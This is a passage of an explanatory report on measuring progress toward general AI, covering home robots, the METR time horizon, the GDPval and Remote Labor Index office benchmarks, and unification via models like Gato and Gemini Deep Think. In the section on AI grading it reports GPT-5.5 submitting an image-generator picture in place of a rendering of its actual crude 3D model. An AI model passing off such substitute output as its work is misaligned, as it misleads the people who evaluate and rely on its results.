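π0.7 has since overtaken part of this table. Ai and colleagues report that it can replace the bag in a trash can, while in February no robot had shown that it could even take a bag out of an indoor bin. On the other hand, the six tasks leave out bathrooms and floors, which any full housecleaning test would include.

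The most reliable robots had the narrowest jobs. One from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. Engineers have so far struggled to make one robot both dependable and able to do many jobs, though they have achieved each separately.

Rivière and Denain think a robot's slowness matters less at home than it seems, because the owner can go out while it works. Slowness would matter in a test that gives people and robots the same time limit. Prices range from about $20,000 for the NEO humanoid to $130,000 for one made by Figure. Rivière and Denain estimate that a $20,000 robot that handled laundry and cleaning with over 90% reliability would open up a large market, since a weekly cleaner at the average American price of $175 a visit costs about as much over two years.

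Standardised tests make robots easier to compare because every developer faces the same chores. Stanford's BEHAVIOR challenge, for example, sets long household tasks in simulated homes. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford HAI's annual survey of AI, describes the move into physical spaces as still early. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) takes its 88% figure from the same survey.

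An 88% failure rate does not necessarily conflict with Physical Intelligence's numbers. A company can choose chores that suit its robot, refine the instructions and give credit for partial success. An average over household tasks depends just as much on which tasks and robots it includes, so neither number gives the chance that a robot can clean a given home.

Standard tests have their own problems. The newsletter itcanthink points out in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* that they need either large-scale simulation or real hardware, and that someone has to reset the scene after every attempt on real hardware. Developers also start to game a benchmark once it becomes widely accepted. On RoboArena, where volunteers compare pairs of robot models, some teams often left their assigned evaluations unfinished.

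### What buyers get

NEO, made by 1X Technologies, costs $20,000 or $499 a month. The Wall Street Journal tested it for a day at the company's headquarters in October 2025. According to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, NEO did not complete any task on its own. An operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that NEO could open a door by itself but probably could not handle tasks longer than 30 seconds.

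1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said NEO would do most tasks on its own during 2026, though not very well at first. Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes a more modest product for the first owners. The robot does basic chores alone, and the company blocks cooking. For unfamiliar work, the owner can book a 1X employee to steer the robot remotely, which also provides training data. In late October 2026, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* still described NEO as working under an operator's control.

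Businesses use remote helpers too. In Physical Intelligence (2026), the robotics firm Weave describes its robots folding laundry in a San Francisco laundromat, with remote specialists stepping in when needed. Another firm, Ultra, packed warehouse orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. These services are useful, but the housecleaning test forbids remote steering, so each remote intervention would count as a failure.

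### Hands, touch, data or intelligence

These failures do not necessarily mean that AI lacks general intelligence as the Council defines it. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make a computer play board games at an adult level than to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility. A common explanation of Moravec's paradox is that movement evolved over a far longer period than abstract reasoning, so people underrate how hard movement is.

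Remote operation provides a rough test of whether a robot is limited by its hardware or its model. If a person can clean a room through the robot's cameras and grippers and the model can't, the hardware is good enough. NEO's operators did manage chores in early press trials, but Smartmania reports that the robot took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. On the heavy folding arms, expert operators did no better than π0.7. Hardware therefore accounts for some of the gap, particularly in speed, but it doesn't explain why NEO needs an operator. Remote control is clumsy, so the comparison probably underestimates what the machines could do.

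Touch matters less than many people expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he had assumed that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensing. Physical Intelligence fine-tuned its model to do such tasks using cameras alone. But Rivière and Denain report that its robots succeeded only about 52% of the time across the challenges, so touch might still help with reliability. Touch is clearly not sufficient, since Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, reports that NEO's hands have touch sensing and force control, but the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

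A shortage of data on movement seems to be a larger part of the explanation. General AI models contain a lot of information about kitchens, but Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that they handled objects far better through a specialised, pretrained vision-language-action model than by controlling the robot directly. When a general model supervised the specialised one, the pair did somewhat worse than the specialised model alone, although the strongest supervisors helped with tasks it could not do by itself. This suggests that working out what to do is no longer the main difficulty, and that robots have to learn physical skills from experience of moving.

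A defender of the milestone could reply that a general intelligence ought to acquire that experience quickly, as people do. The objection is fair if AGI means the ability to learn, but people bring a lifetime of using their hands to any new chore, so their practice is hard to compare with a robot's. Some of the failures also look cognitive, such as opening and closing the same drawer again and again, which better fingers would not prevent.

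If the official who wrote down her likelihoods in advance takes Moravec's paradox seriously, she might lower the likelihood of a pass in worlds with AGI from 80% to 50%, because AGI could come before robots with good enough bodies and data. With her other numbers unchanged, she would learn little about AGI from the housecleaning test, since a pass would raise her estimate from 20% to only 24% and a failure would lower it to only 17%.

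## Judging the broadening of narrow AI: office and computer work

Office and computer work is a fairer test of the broadening pathway than housecleaning, because an AI doesn't need hands to do it. On one large set of office tasks, experts rated a single model's work as good as a professional's or better about three-quarters of the time. On a set of real freelance projects, the best model that human judges had scored by July 2026 failed about five out of six. Both results are credible, and estimates of how broad AI has become depend heavily on which kind of task is used.

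### Measuring breadth and structure separately

Breadth and structure need separate measures, because a developer can extend a system to more kinds of task without making it better at unstructured ones, or the reverse.

Breadth is the number of kinds of work in which a system meets a stated standard. An evaluator measures it by giving the system equally clear instructions for each kind of work and counting the kinds in which it meets the standard. The average score over all tasks is a poor measure of breadth because it also rises when the system improves at work it could already do.

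Structure is the part of the job that someone does before the system starts, such as stating the goal, collecting the files and providing a way to check the answer. An evaluator measures how much a system relies on this help by removing some of it and leaving the rest of the task unchanged.

Suppose system A passes in 40 of 44 occupations with full instructions, but in only 8 with a short note. System B passes in 15 with full instructions and 14 with a short note. System A is broader, but system B copes better with a lack of structure. Averaging the two tests would put A ahead by 24 to 14.5 and hide B's advantage.

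A task's length is separate from these properties, though people often mistake it for one of them. A long task can be narrow and precisely specified, and a colleague's vague request may take only ten minutes.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of progress on computer work is the time horizon, which is estimated by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

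People do the tasks first to establish how long each one takes. Professionals with about five years' experience on average made more than 800 timed attempts, and a task's length is the geometric mean time of the successful ones. For 21 tasks without such timings, the researchers estimated the length themselves. The shortest tasks take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a financial testing tool run 30 times faster.

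The AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, the researchers fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success for a task of any length:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

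The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%, and Kwa and colleagues found that it was typically about a fifth of the 50% horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes, so at that ratio its 80% horizon would be 22 minutes. By the same curve, it would succeed 95% of the time only on tasks of under four minutes, though METR doesn't have enough tasks to check that. The 50% figure is therefore of little use to anyone who needs dependable work.

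A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The human times also need careful interpretation, because the people timed were new to each project. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If that ratio held generally, a two-hour task for a newcomer would take an experienced colleague between 7 and 24 minutes, and an eight-hour horizon would represent much less work than a normal employee does in a day.

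### Values to 2026 and the limit of the tasks

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| o1 | 2024 | 39 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The value for Claude Opus 4.6 appears in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). METR measured the two 2026 models on a larger set of tasks, so their values are not strictly comparable with the others. The choice of tasks affects the values considerably. In its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR put GPT-5 at 214 minutes on the larger set. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent values by up to 20%.

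Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Later data suggest a faster pace. Poleg's online dashboard, which uses METR's results file, gives a doubling time of 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. METR's January update gave 89 days for models since 2024. The commentary *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent doubling time at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The most recent rates are based on fewer models and are less certain.

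In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To locate a model's 50% point, the researchers need many tasks that it fails about half the time. Once a model passes nearly every task, they have little evidence of where its success rate drops, and a few results can shift the estimate by hours.

New long tasks are expensive to make because several experts may have to spend days on each, and fewer than half of the attempts at the longer tasks in the original study succeeded. Realistic long projects also tend to need human graders, because no simple program can measure the quality of the result. METR's task set has therefore reached its limit, but this doesn't show whether the models' abilities have also reached a limit.

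A horizon of a month, even if accurate, would be weak evidence of breadth. METR's tasks come mainly from three technical fields, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Its tasks are also self-contained and clearly specified, so the horizon does not measure how well a model handles unstructured work.

### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues examined structure directly by scoring tasks for "messiness", using 16 features that real work often has and benchmarks often lack. For example, a single mistake may do permanent damage, the environment may change while the model is working, or the instructions may leave out part of what the grader will look for. Two contractors and a researcher labelled the tasks, and each task scored one point for every feature it had.

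After allowing for task length, each additional messy feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. A model with a 60% chance of completing one task would therefore have about a 28% chance of completing another of the same length with four more messy features. Messiness explained only about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain, so two equally messy tasks could still differ greatly in difficulty.

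The trend over time was more encouraging for broadening. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the cleaner half. Models did worse on messy tasks throughout, but progress on them showed no sign of stalling.

That finding covers only moderate messiness. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Extending the straight line into that range would soon predict success rates below zero, so the data can't be used to estimate success there. The 8-point penalty may also be too high for other models, because the researchers chose features they expected to be hard for the models of the time.

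Removing structure from a single task is a cleaner test. Kwa and colleagues took a task of finding a fact in a collection of documents, then gave the files meaningless names and made the prompt vaguer. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original prompt mentioned an "AR report", so o1 often searched for that exact phrase, failed to find it because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. Without the misleading clue, it searched more widely. Evaluators therefore can't assume that whatever makes a task harder for people also makes it harder for a model.

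On office work, GPT-5 did worse with shorter instructions, which is the more expected result. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) cut the instructions for a set of professional tasks to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to format the result. Its performance fell mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

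### GDPval: documents from 44 occupations

GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work, is designed to be broad. It covers 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and property managers. OpenAI looked at the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP and chose the highest-earning occupations in them that people do mostly on computers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

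Other experts in the same occupation compared the results for 220 of these tasks without being told who or what had produced them. They could sometimes guess, because models have recognisable styles. Pairs of experts agreed only 71% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

In the first results, from 2025, the graders rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's documents as good as the professional's or better. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score in February 2026, 74%, with wins in 60% of the comparisons and ties in 14%.

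A professional still has to check the documents an AI produces, even good ones. GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the experts, but when Patwardhan and colleagues included the time to review each result and redo the bad ones, the overall speed-up fell to 1.12 times. Their estimate left out the harm from catastrophic errors, which made up about 3% of GPT-5's losing entries.

### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

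*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, most of them from the online marketplace Upwork. Each comes with the original brief, the client's files and the finished work. The projects include product design, architecture, animation, music and data analysis. They took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, though half took less than 11.5 hours.

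Three evaluators compare the model's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the model's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects in which a majority judges the model's work acceptable and at least as good as the freelancer's.

The best agent in October 2025, Manus, succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. Many failures were basic, such as a video that ran for 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes. Across all agents, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%, and some submissions had more than one fault. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

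The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives later scores of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* give 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project out of 240. With that many projects, a score of 15.8% has a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 21%.

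Some of the increase may come from better test conditions. The evaluators now give each model up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticises its drafts. The model clearly matters too, since Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did much worse than Fable 5, although Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the other two had $50.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
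| Tasks | Written by experts from their own work | Past freelance projects |
| Range | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 23 categories, mostly visual and audio work |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Instructions | Complete and self-contained | Complete and self-contained |
| Judgement | Experts compare unlabelled results | Evaluators decide whether a client would accept the work |
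| First top score | 47.6% (2025) | 2.5% (2025) |
| Newest top score found | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

### Why the scores are so far apart

In February 2026 the top scores were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests give the model a complete brief and only the files it needs, so the gap between the scores is weak evidence of how well models handle messy, unstructured projects.

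The type of output is a better explanation. GDPval mostly requires text, spreadsheets and slides, while most freelance projects produce visual or audio work. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often could not check their own visual and audio work, so they missed mistakes that were obvious to a person. The standard for passing may also differ, since an expert can prefer one of two documents without considering whether a client would pay for it.

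Task length seems to matter less than one might expect. GDPval scores fell as tasks got longer, but success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as the time a person would need increased. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or coding projects that would take a person hours, yet they fail at quick jobs such as transcribing music. The Center for AI Safety concluded that a time horizon can't summarise such varied work, which is a strong reason not to treat METR's time horizon as a measure of general ability.

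Poor tools probably lowered the first freelance scores, but they explain only a small part of the gap. Models originally had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Brand and Burnham report that Opus 4.5 reached only about 4% even after the evaluators had improved the setup.

A third test, APEX-Agents, has models do banking, consulting and legal tasks in file systems deliberately filled with irrelevant material. The top score in February 2026 was 30%. The tasks had also been revised to make them harder for models, so the irrelevant material may not explain the low score.

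For an official judging breadth, results by type of work are more useful than any of these averages. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models nearly matched professionals in some occupations, while every model scored low in others. A system is broadening if it passes in more types of work from one year to the next. If only its average rises, it may just be improving at the same work.

The official should also check whether people or an AI did the grading. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on earlier models, but the judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while people scored it at 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of its crude 3D model. A judge would have noticed this only by opening the 3D file.

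Both tests leave out much of ordinary office work, so even perfect scores would not show that AI can do all of it. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on talking to other people or on a lot of unwritten knowledge, and the Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, project management and other work with clients or teams. These are some of the least structured parts of a job. Brand and Burnham therefore expect AI that scores highly to turn professionals into people who delegate and check work, but not to replace whole jobs.

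### Whether widening adds up to generality

Some critics think that no amount of progress on such tests would lead to general AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the belief that it would the first-step fallacy. Researchers who commit this fallacy have an early success, assume that it lies on a continuous path to human-level intelligence, and then count every improvement as progress along that path. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

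In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes four fallacies, the first of which is that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. She argues that this view overlooks the obstacle of common sense, the vast and mostly unspoken knowledge that people use in any situation.

The objection is powerful because scores can rise whether or not the approach leads to general intelligence. If a monkey climbs a tree to reach the moon, measurements of its height will show steady progress until it reaches the top.

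Sublime (2024) argues in *The AI Race* that current neural networks are a poor basis for AGI because of limitations like those of DeepMind's AlphaStar. AlphaStar beat top players at the strategy game *StarCraft II*, but at first it could play only one of the three sides and only on maps it knew. Even weak human players have no difficulty with a new map.

The models in the office tests, however, are not narrow in the way AlphaStar was. The same model can prepare a quotation for medical equipment, write up an insurance investigation and answer a question about a pension plan. Mazeika and colleagues draw a similar contrast with the electronic calculator, which replaced human calculators but could not do the jobs those people moved on to. They expect that an AI able to do all current remote work, without having been fitted to the test, would probably have general skills it could apply to new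 jobs.

This reply refutes the claim that AI can only be a collection of separate tricks, but it doesn't settle whether the remaining work is of the same kind. A critic can accept that models write good documents in 44 occupations and still point out that somebody first turned each job into a complete, self-contained brief. Knowing what to put in the brief may require common sense, and the tests mostly don't cover that step.

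The messiness results are slight evidence for a continuum, because performance fell gradually as tasks became messier and improved at both levels of messiness. There could still be a barrier among tasks with a messiness score of 9 or more, for which METR had no data.

Critics who share Mitchell's view should therefore change their minds if models improve at those messy tasks about as fast as they did at cleaner ones, and if shortening the instructions no longer makes much difference. The case would be stronger if models also improved at kinds of work that developers had not specially trained them for.

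Supporters of broadening should change their view if scores on clean tasks approach 100% while scores on messy ones stay flat through several generations of models. They should also reconsider if every new kind of work needs its own training data, because developers would then be adding narrow skills one at a time, much as they did before 2016, though faster.

Both sides could agree on a test in advance. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, so an evaluator could collect new projects from some of the other categories, excluding physical work, and keep them secret until developers had frozen their models. Each project would come with either a full brief or a short note from the client, and the model could ask the client questions in either case. The evaluator would publish how many categories each model passed with full briefs and with short notes, and repeat the test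 every year with new projects.

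## Judging unification: whether one method now does the work of many

In 2016, a large company could have used a different kind of AI in each department. The five "tribes" of AI that the National Science and Technology Council took from Pedro Domingos had methods suited to different work. The company might have planned deliveries with explicit rules, filtered email with probabilistic inference, and made recommendations by comparing customers with past ones. It might also have labelled photographs with a neural network and improved the shape of an antenna with simulated evolution.

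One kind of neural network, the transformer, can handle text, images, sound and actions. Developers have reached the Council's example milestone in some domains, because a single method now covers applications that used to require several. But they have not shown that one trained model can replace the best specialised systems everywhere, and many strong systems still combine a neural network with conventional software.

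### Four things to unify

The Council's milestone refers to "a single method", which could mean at least four things. The learning rule is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters. Nearly all neural networks use backpropagation, which calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the error, so that training can adjust them all to reduce it. The network design is the arrangement of layers and connections. The training objective is the formula that scores the model's output during training. The trained model is the finished set of parameters, or weights.

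| What developers unify | Test |
|---|---|
| Learning rule | Does the same procedure train the best system in each domain? |
| Network design | Given equal data and computing power, does one design match the best specialised design in each domain? |
| Training objective | Can developers use the same scoring formula for every task? |
| Trained model | Does one frozen set of weights match the best specialist at each task? |

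*Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) describes two waves of unification. In the first, around 2015, deep learning marginalized other methods, at least in vision and language research, making backpropagation the common learning rule in those fields. In the second, transformers displaced the convolutional networks that had dominated work on images and the recurrent networks that had dominated work on text.

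An official could have declared the milestone reached before the Council published it if a shared learning rule was enough, but would probably still be waiting if the milestone required a shared trained model. The two are easy to confuse because researchers often call both "one model". In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) note that researchers training game-playing AI commonly use the same design and settings for every game but train new weights for each.

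### How text, images and actions become one sequence

A single trained model can work across media only if those media share a format. The usual solution is to cut everything into tokens, which are small numbered units, and train a transformer to predict the next token.

For Gato, a model that DeepMind built in 2022, Reed and colleagues converted text, button presses and continuous measurements into whole numbers called tokens. Each word or part of a word gets a number from 0 to 31,999. Button presses in a video game become numbers from 0 to 1,023. The researchers rescale continuous measurements, such as the force at a robot's joint, to between −1 and 1, divide that range into 1,024 equal steps, and add 32,000 to the step number to keep the result separate from text. A rescaled value of 0.5 falls in step 768 and becomes token 32,768.

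The researchers cut each image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and a small additional network converts each square into the same internal format as the other tokens. Gato did not use sound, but developers can treat it similarly by cutting a recording into short slices and giving each slice the number of the closest entry in a learned list.

The transformer then processes the sequence in order. It gives every possible next token a probability, based on all the tokens before it:

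P(sequence) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

Training raises the probability P that Gato gives to the token that came next in the data. The penalty for each token is −log P, so the penalty is 1.39 if Gato gave the correct button press a probability of 25% and 0.69 if it gave 50%. Reed and colleagues counted this penalty only for text and actions, so Gato learned to respond to pictures but not to produce them.

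When Gato plays a game, the latest screen is added to its input sequence, and the model generates a token for a button press. The console carries out the press and supplies a new screen. In a captioning task, the same weights generate words instead. A recorded demonstration at the start of the sequence shows which task to do.

Next-token prediction is common but not universal. The π0.5 cleaning robot, for example, uses a transformer that generates movements by refining random numbers.

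### From eight tasks to hundreds

In *One Model To Learn Them All*, Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues (2017) made the most ambitious attempt at a shared model before Gato. They trained one network on eight tasks: labelling images, captioning them, recognising speech, parsing English sentences and four kinds of translation. Each medium had its own small subnetwork to convert data into a shared format. The tasks shared the rest of the network's weights, but its design was still partly a collection of components invented for different domains, such as convolutions from vision and attention from translation.

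The model was well behind the best specialised systems. Its five best guesses included the right label for 86% of images, against 95% for the leading system, and its English-to-German translations scored 21.2 on a standard measure, against 26.0.

Training on all eight tasks together still helped with some of them. Accuracy on speech was 41%, up from 23% for the same kind of model trained on speech alone, while accuracy on images slipped from 67% to 66%. Kaiser and colleagues also found that training on images, oddly, helped with parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure. Adding images raised the share of completely correct parses from 11.7% to 12.7%, and training on all eight tasks raised it to 14.5%. But the eight-task model had four times as many specialised components as the single-task models, so extra capacity may account for some of the gains.

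Gato replaced this assortment with one transformer of about 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 604 tasks. It could play Atari games, caption photographs, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. On over 450 tasks, it scored above 50% on a scale where 0% is random behaviour and 100% is an expert program's score. That is a low standard, and Gato's conversation was often superficial or wrong.

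The experts were narrow systems. For the simulated control tasks, which made up most of the training data, Reed and colleagues used recordings of reinforcement-learning programs that each specialised in one environment, and trained Gato to imitate their more successful attempts. Gato combined these existing skills in one model, but researchers had to build the specialists first.

At this size, sharing one model across many tasks also seems to have hurt Gato's performance. A second model with the same design and number of parameters, trained on Atari alone, beat the average human score in 44 games, while Gato matched or beat that score in 23. The researchers had kept Gato small enough to control a robot in real time, and larger versions did better in their tests, so a bigger model might have closed the gap.

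"A Generalist Agent" tested whether joint training helped with new tasks by withholding four tasks from the training data of a smaller version of Gato, then fine-tuning the model on a limited number of demonstrations of them.

| Withheld task | Effect of earlier training |
|---|---|
| Swing up a pole in a simulation | Training on everything worked best. Images and text alone gave no benefit. |
| Assemble parts with a simulated arm | Training on everything worked best, by a smaller margin. Images and text alone made performance worse. |
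| Collect apples in a 3D world | Training on the same kind of world was enough, and other control data added nothing. Images and text alone helped. |
| Play a boxing game | A model with no earlier training seemed to do better than any of the others. |

These results are mixed. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) similarly judged that Gato did not fully benefit from its shared framework.

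Later models show more benefit from sharing one model across tasks. *TMT* (2024) treats speech, images and text as three languages, so that captioning a picture becomes a kind of translation. One joint model beat six separately trained ones at everything except producing images from text, where it was marginally worse. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) starts from a language model that can already interpret pictures and adapts it to robots, games and computer screens. The agent closely matched or outperformed specialist systems on many tests. In one, it picked up objects in unfamiliar simulated rooms 83% of the time, more than a specialist with direct access to the simulator's data.

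Engineers still have to choose among competing ways to represent actions. *OmniActor* (2025) describes several for combining screen navigation with robot control, including one that marks movements on the image and another that converts them into a special set of tokens.

The trained-model test is harder to apply to commercial products. An assistant that accepts speech and pictures might be one model or several behind one interface, and an official often can't tell which unless the developer discloses it.

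### The Mathematical Olympiad before and after

The clearest case of one model replacing several systems is Google DeepMind's work on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The company used two specialised systems on the 2024 problems and a single model on the 2025 problems.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| System | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think |
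| Score | 28 out of 42, one point below gold | 35 out of 42, a gold-medal score |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Language | Formal languages, after people translated the problems | Ordinary language from start to finish |
| Time | Minutes for one problem, up to three days for others | Within the contest's 4.5-hour limit |

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof, one of the earlier systems. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero, a reinforcement-learning method that had mastered chess and Go. It searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and trained on each proof that passed to prepare for harder problems. During the contest, AlphaProof also trained on variations of the problems until it could solve the originals.

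AlphaGeometry 2 paired a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that draws conclusions from explicit rules of geometry. In one problem, the system added a point to the diagram, which created several pairs of similar triangles and made the proof possible. It finished the proof 19 seconds after receiving the translated problem. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, but neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

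Deep Think explored several possible solutions in parallel, combined them and wrote its proofs in prose, without using a formal language or geometry engine. By the Council's standard, this is unification within Olympiad mathematics, because one model did what had required two systems and human translators a year earlier.

The model was still specialised. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025) report that Google gave it additional reinforcement learning on mathematical reasoning and proofs, access to a selection of good solutions, and instructions that included general hints about Olympiad problems. The official graders confirmed that the answers were correct but did not examine the system, so the account of how it worked is Google's own.

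Results from public models suggest that these additions mattered. *MathArena* (2025) found that the models it tested scored below 40% on the same contest, compared with Deep Think's 83%. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* gives the additions less weight, arguing that available models already had much of the necessary ability and Deep Think put it to use. If so, the specialisation was fairly light, more like refining an existing model than building a separate one.

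The contrast between the two years is also slightly overstated, because Google DeepMind had already tried a natural-language system on the 2024 problems, with promising results, and continued to develop the formal systems after 2025.

In July 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their AI systems had achieved perfect scores at a top maths contest, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so. The investor Deedy Das also reported full marks for four other models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. However, Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that AI agents graded those four, while the contest's organisers graded Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's entries. Das's informal test is still relevant to unification because Kimi K3 is a general-purpose model. If independent graders confirmed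 that such a model had succeeded without special preparation, the remaining specialisation would look much less important.

### Specialised models, tools and the bitter lesson

Other systems have kept the specialised parts. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, is a transformer like many language models, but its developers trained it for that one problem, with its own objective and weights. It could count as evidence that one network design now serves many tasks, but against the claim that one trained model does.

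Many language models also rely on outside tools, such as search engines to find facts, code to do calculations and proof checkers to verify proofs. *LAMP* (2026), which presents a system for writing and repairing proofs in Lean, reviews several ways to use a language model with a proof checker. In one of the earliest, GPT-f, a transformer proposed single steps and a search procedure chose which unfinished proof to extend. Others retrieve useful results from a mathematical library or turn an informal sketch into formal steps.

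The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus considers such systems hybrids of neural and symbolic methods. On this view, their success is evidence against the idea that one neural network can do everything, because the symbolic part supplies exact reasoning that the network lacks. Google DeepMind's description of AlphaGeometry 2 as a "neuro-symbolic hybrid system" supports his reading of that case. The company also notes that language models can produce plausible but incorrect steps, which is a reason to use a checker.

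The main argument on the other side is the "bitter lesson", from a 2019 essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton. He argued that researchers repeatedly build human knowledge into their systems, gain a short-term advantage, and then lose to general methods that make better use of growing computing power. Reed and colleagues cite the essay in support of training one large model on everything. Google's Olympiad results seem to fit this pattern, since the company dropped the hand-built geometry rules and scored higher a year later.

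Marcus and Sutton disagree less than they seem to. Sutton named two general methods, learning and search, and one of his examples was the chess program that beat Kasparov by searching through enormous numbers of moves. A supporter of Marcus could call the same search symbolic. Lean also doesn't fit the bitter lesson neatly. People wrote its rules by hand, but the rules apply to proofs in any branch of mathematics. AlphaGeometry's engine works only for geometry, so Sutton's argument is stronger against it.

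Sutton and Marcus differ on whether symbolic parts will remain necessary as networks improve, and an evaluator can test this by comparing how models perform with and without symbolic tools. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 problems when it can run code and 60 when it can't. If its successor solves 95 and 90, the benefit of the tool has fallen from 30 problems to 5, which would support Sutton's argument. If the successor solves 98 and 65, the benefit has grown to 33, which would favor Marcus's. The test needs fresh problems that are hard enough for both models, since a tool can't add much to a score already close to 100.

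Checking proofs may remain useful even if a network eventually writes good ones alone. A mathematician who receives a 200-page proof from a model with an average success rate of 99% still wants to know whether this particular proof is right. Luong and Lockhart expect the most valuable systems to combine fluency in ordinary language with formal verification. Depending on a tool doesn't make a system narrow, since people also use calculators and ask colleagues to check their work. But an official who wants to claim unification has to say in advance whether the tools count as part of the method, because a language model with a search engine, a code interpreter and a proof checker may be one product that uses several methods.

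### Whether unification is evidence of general AI

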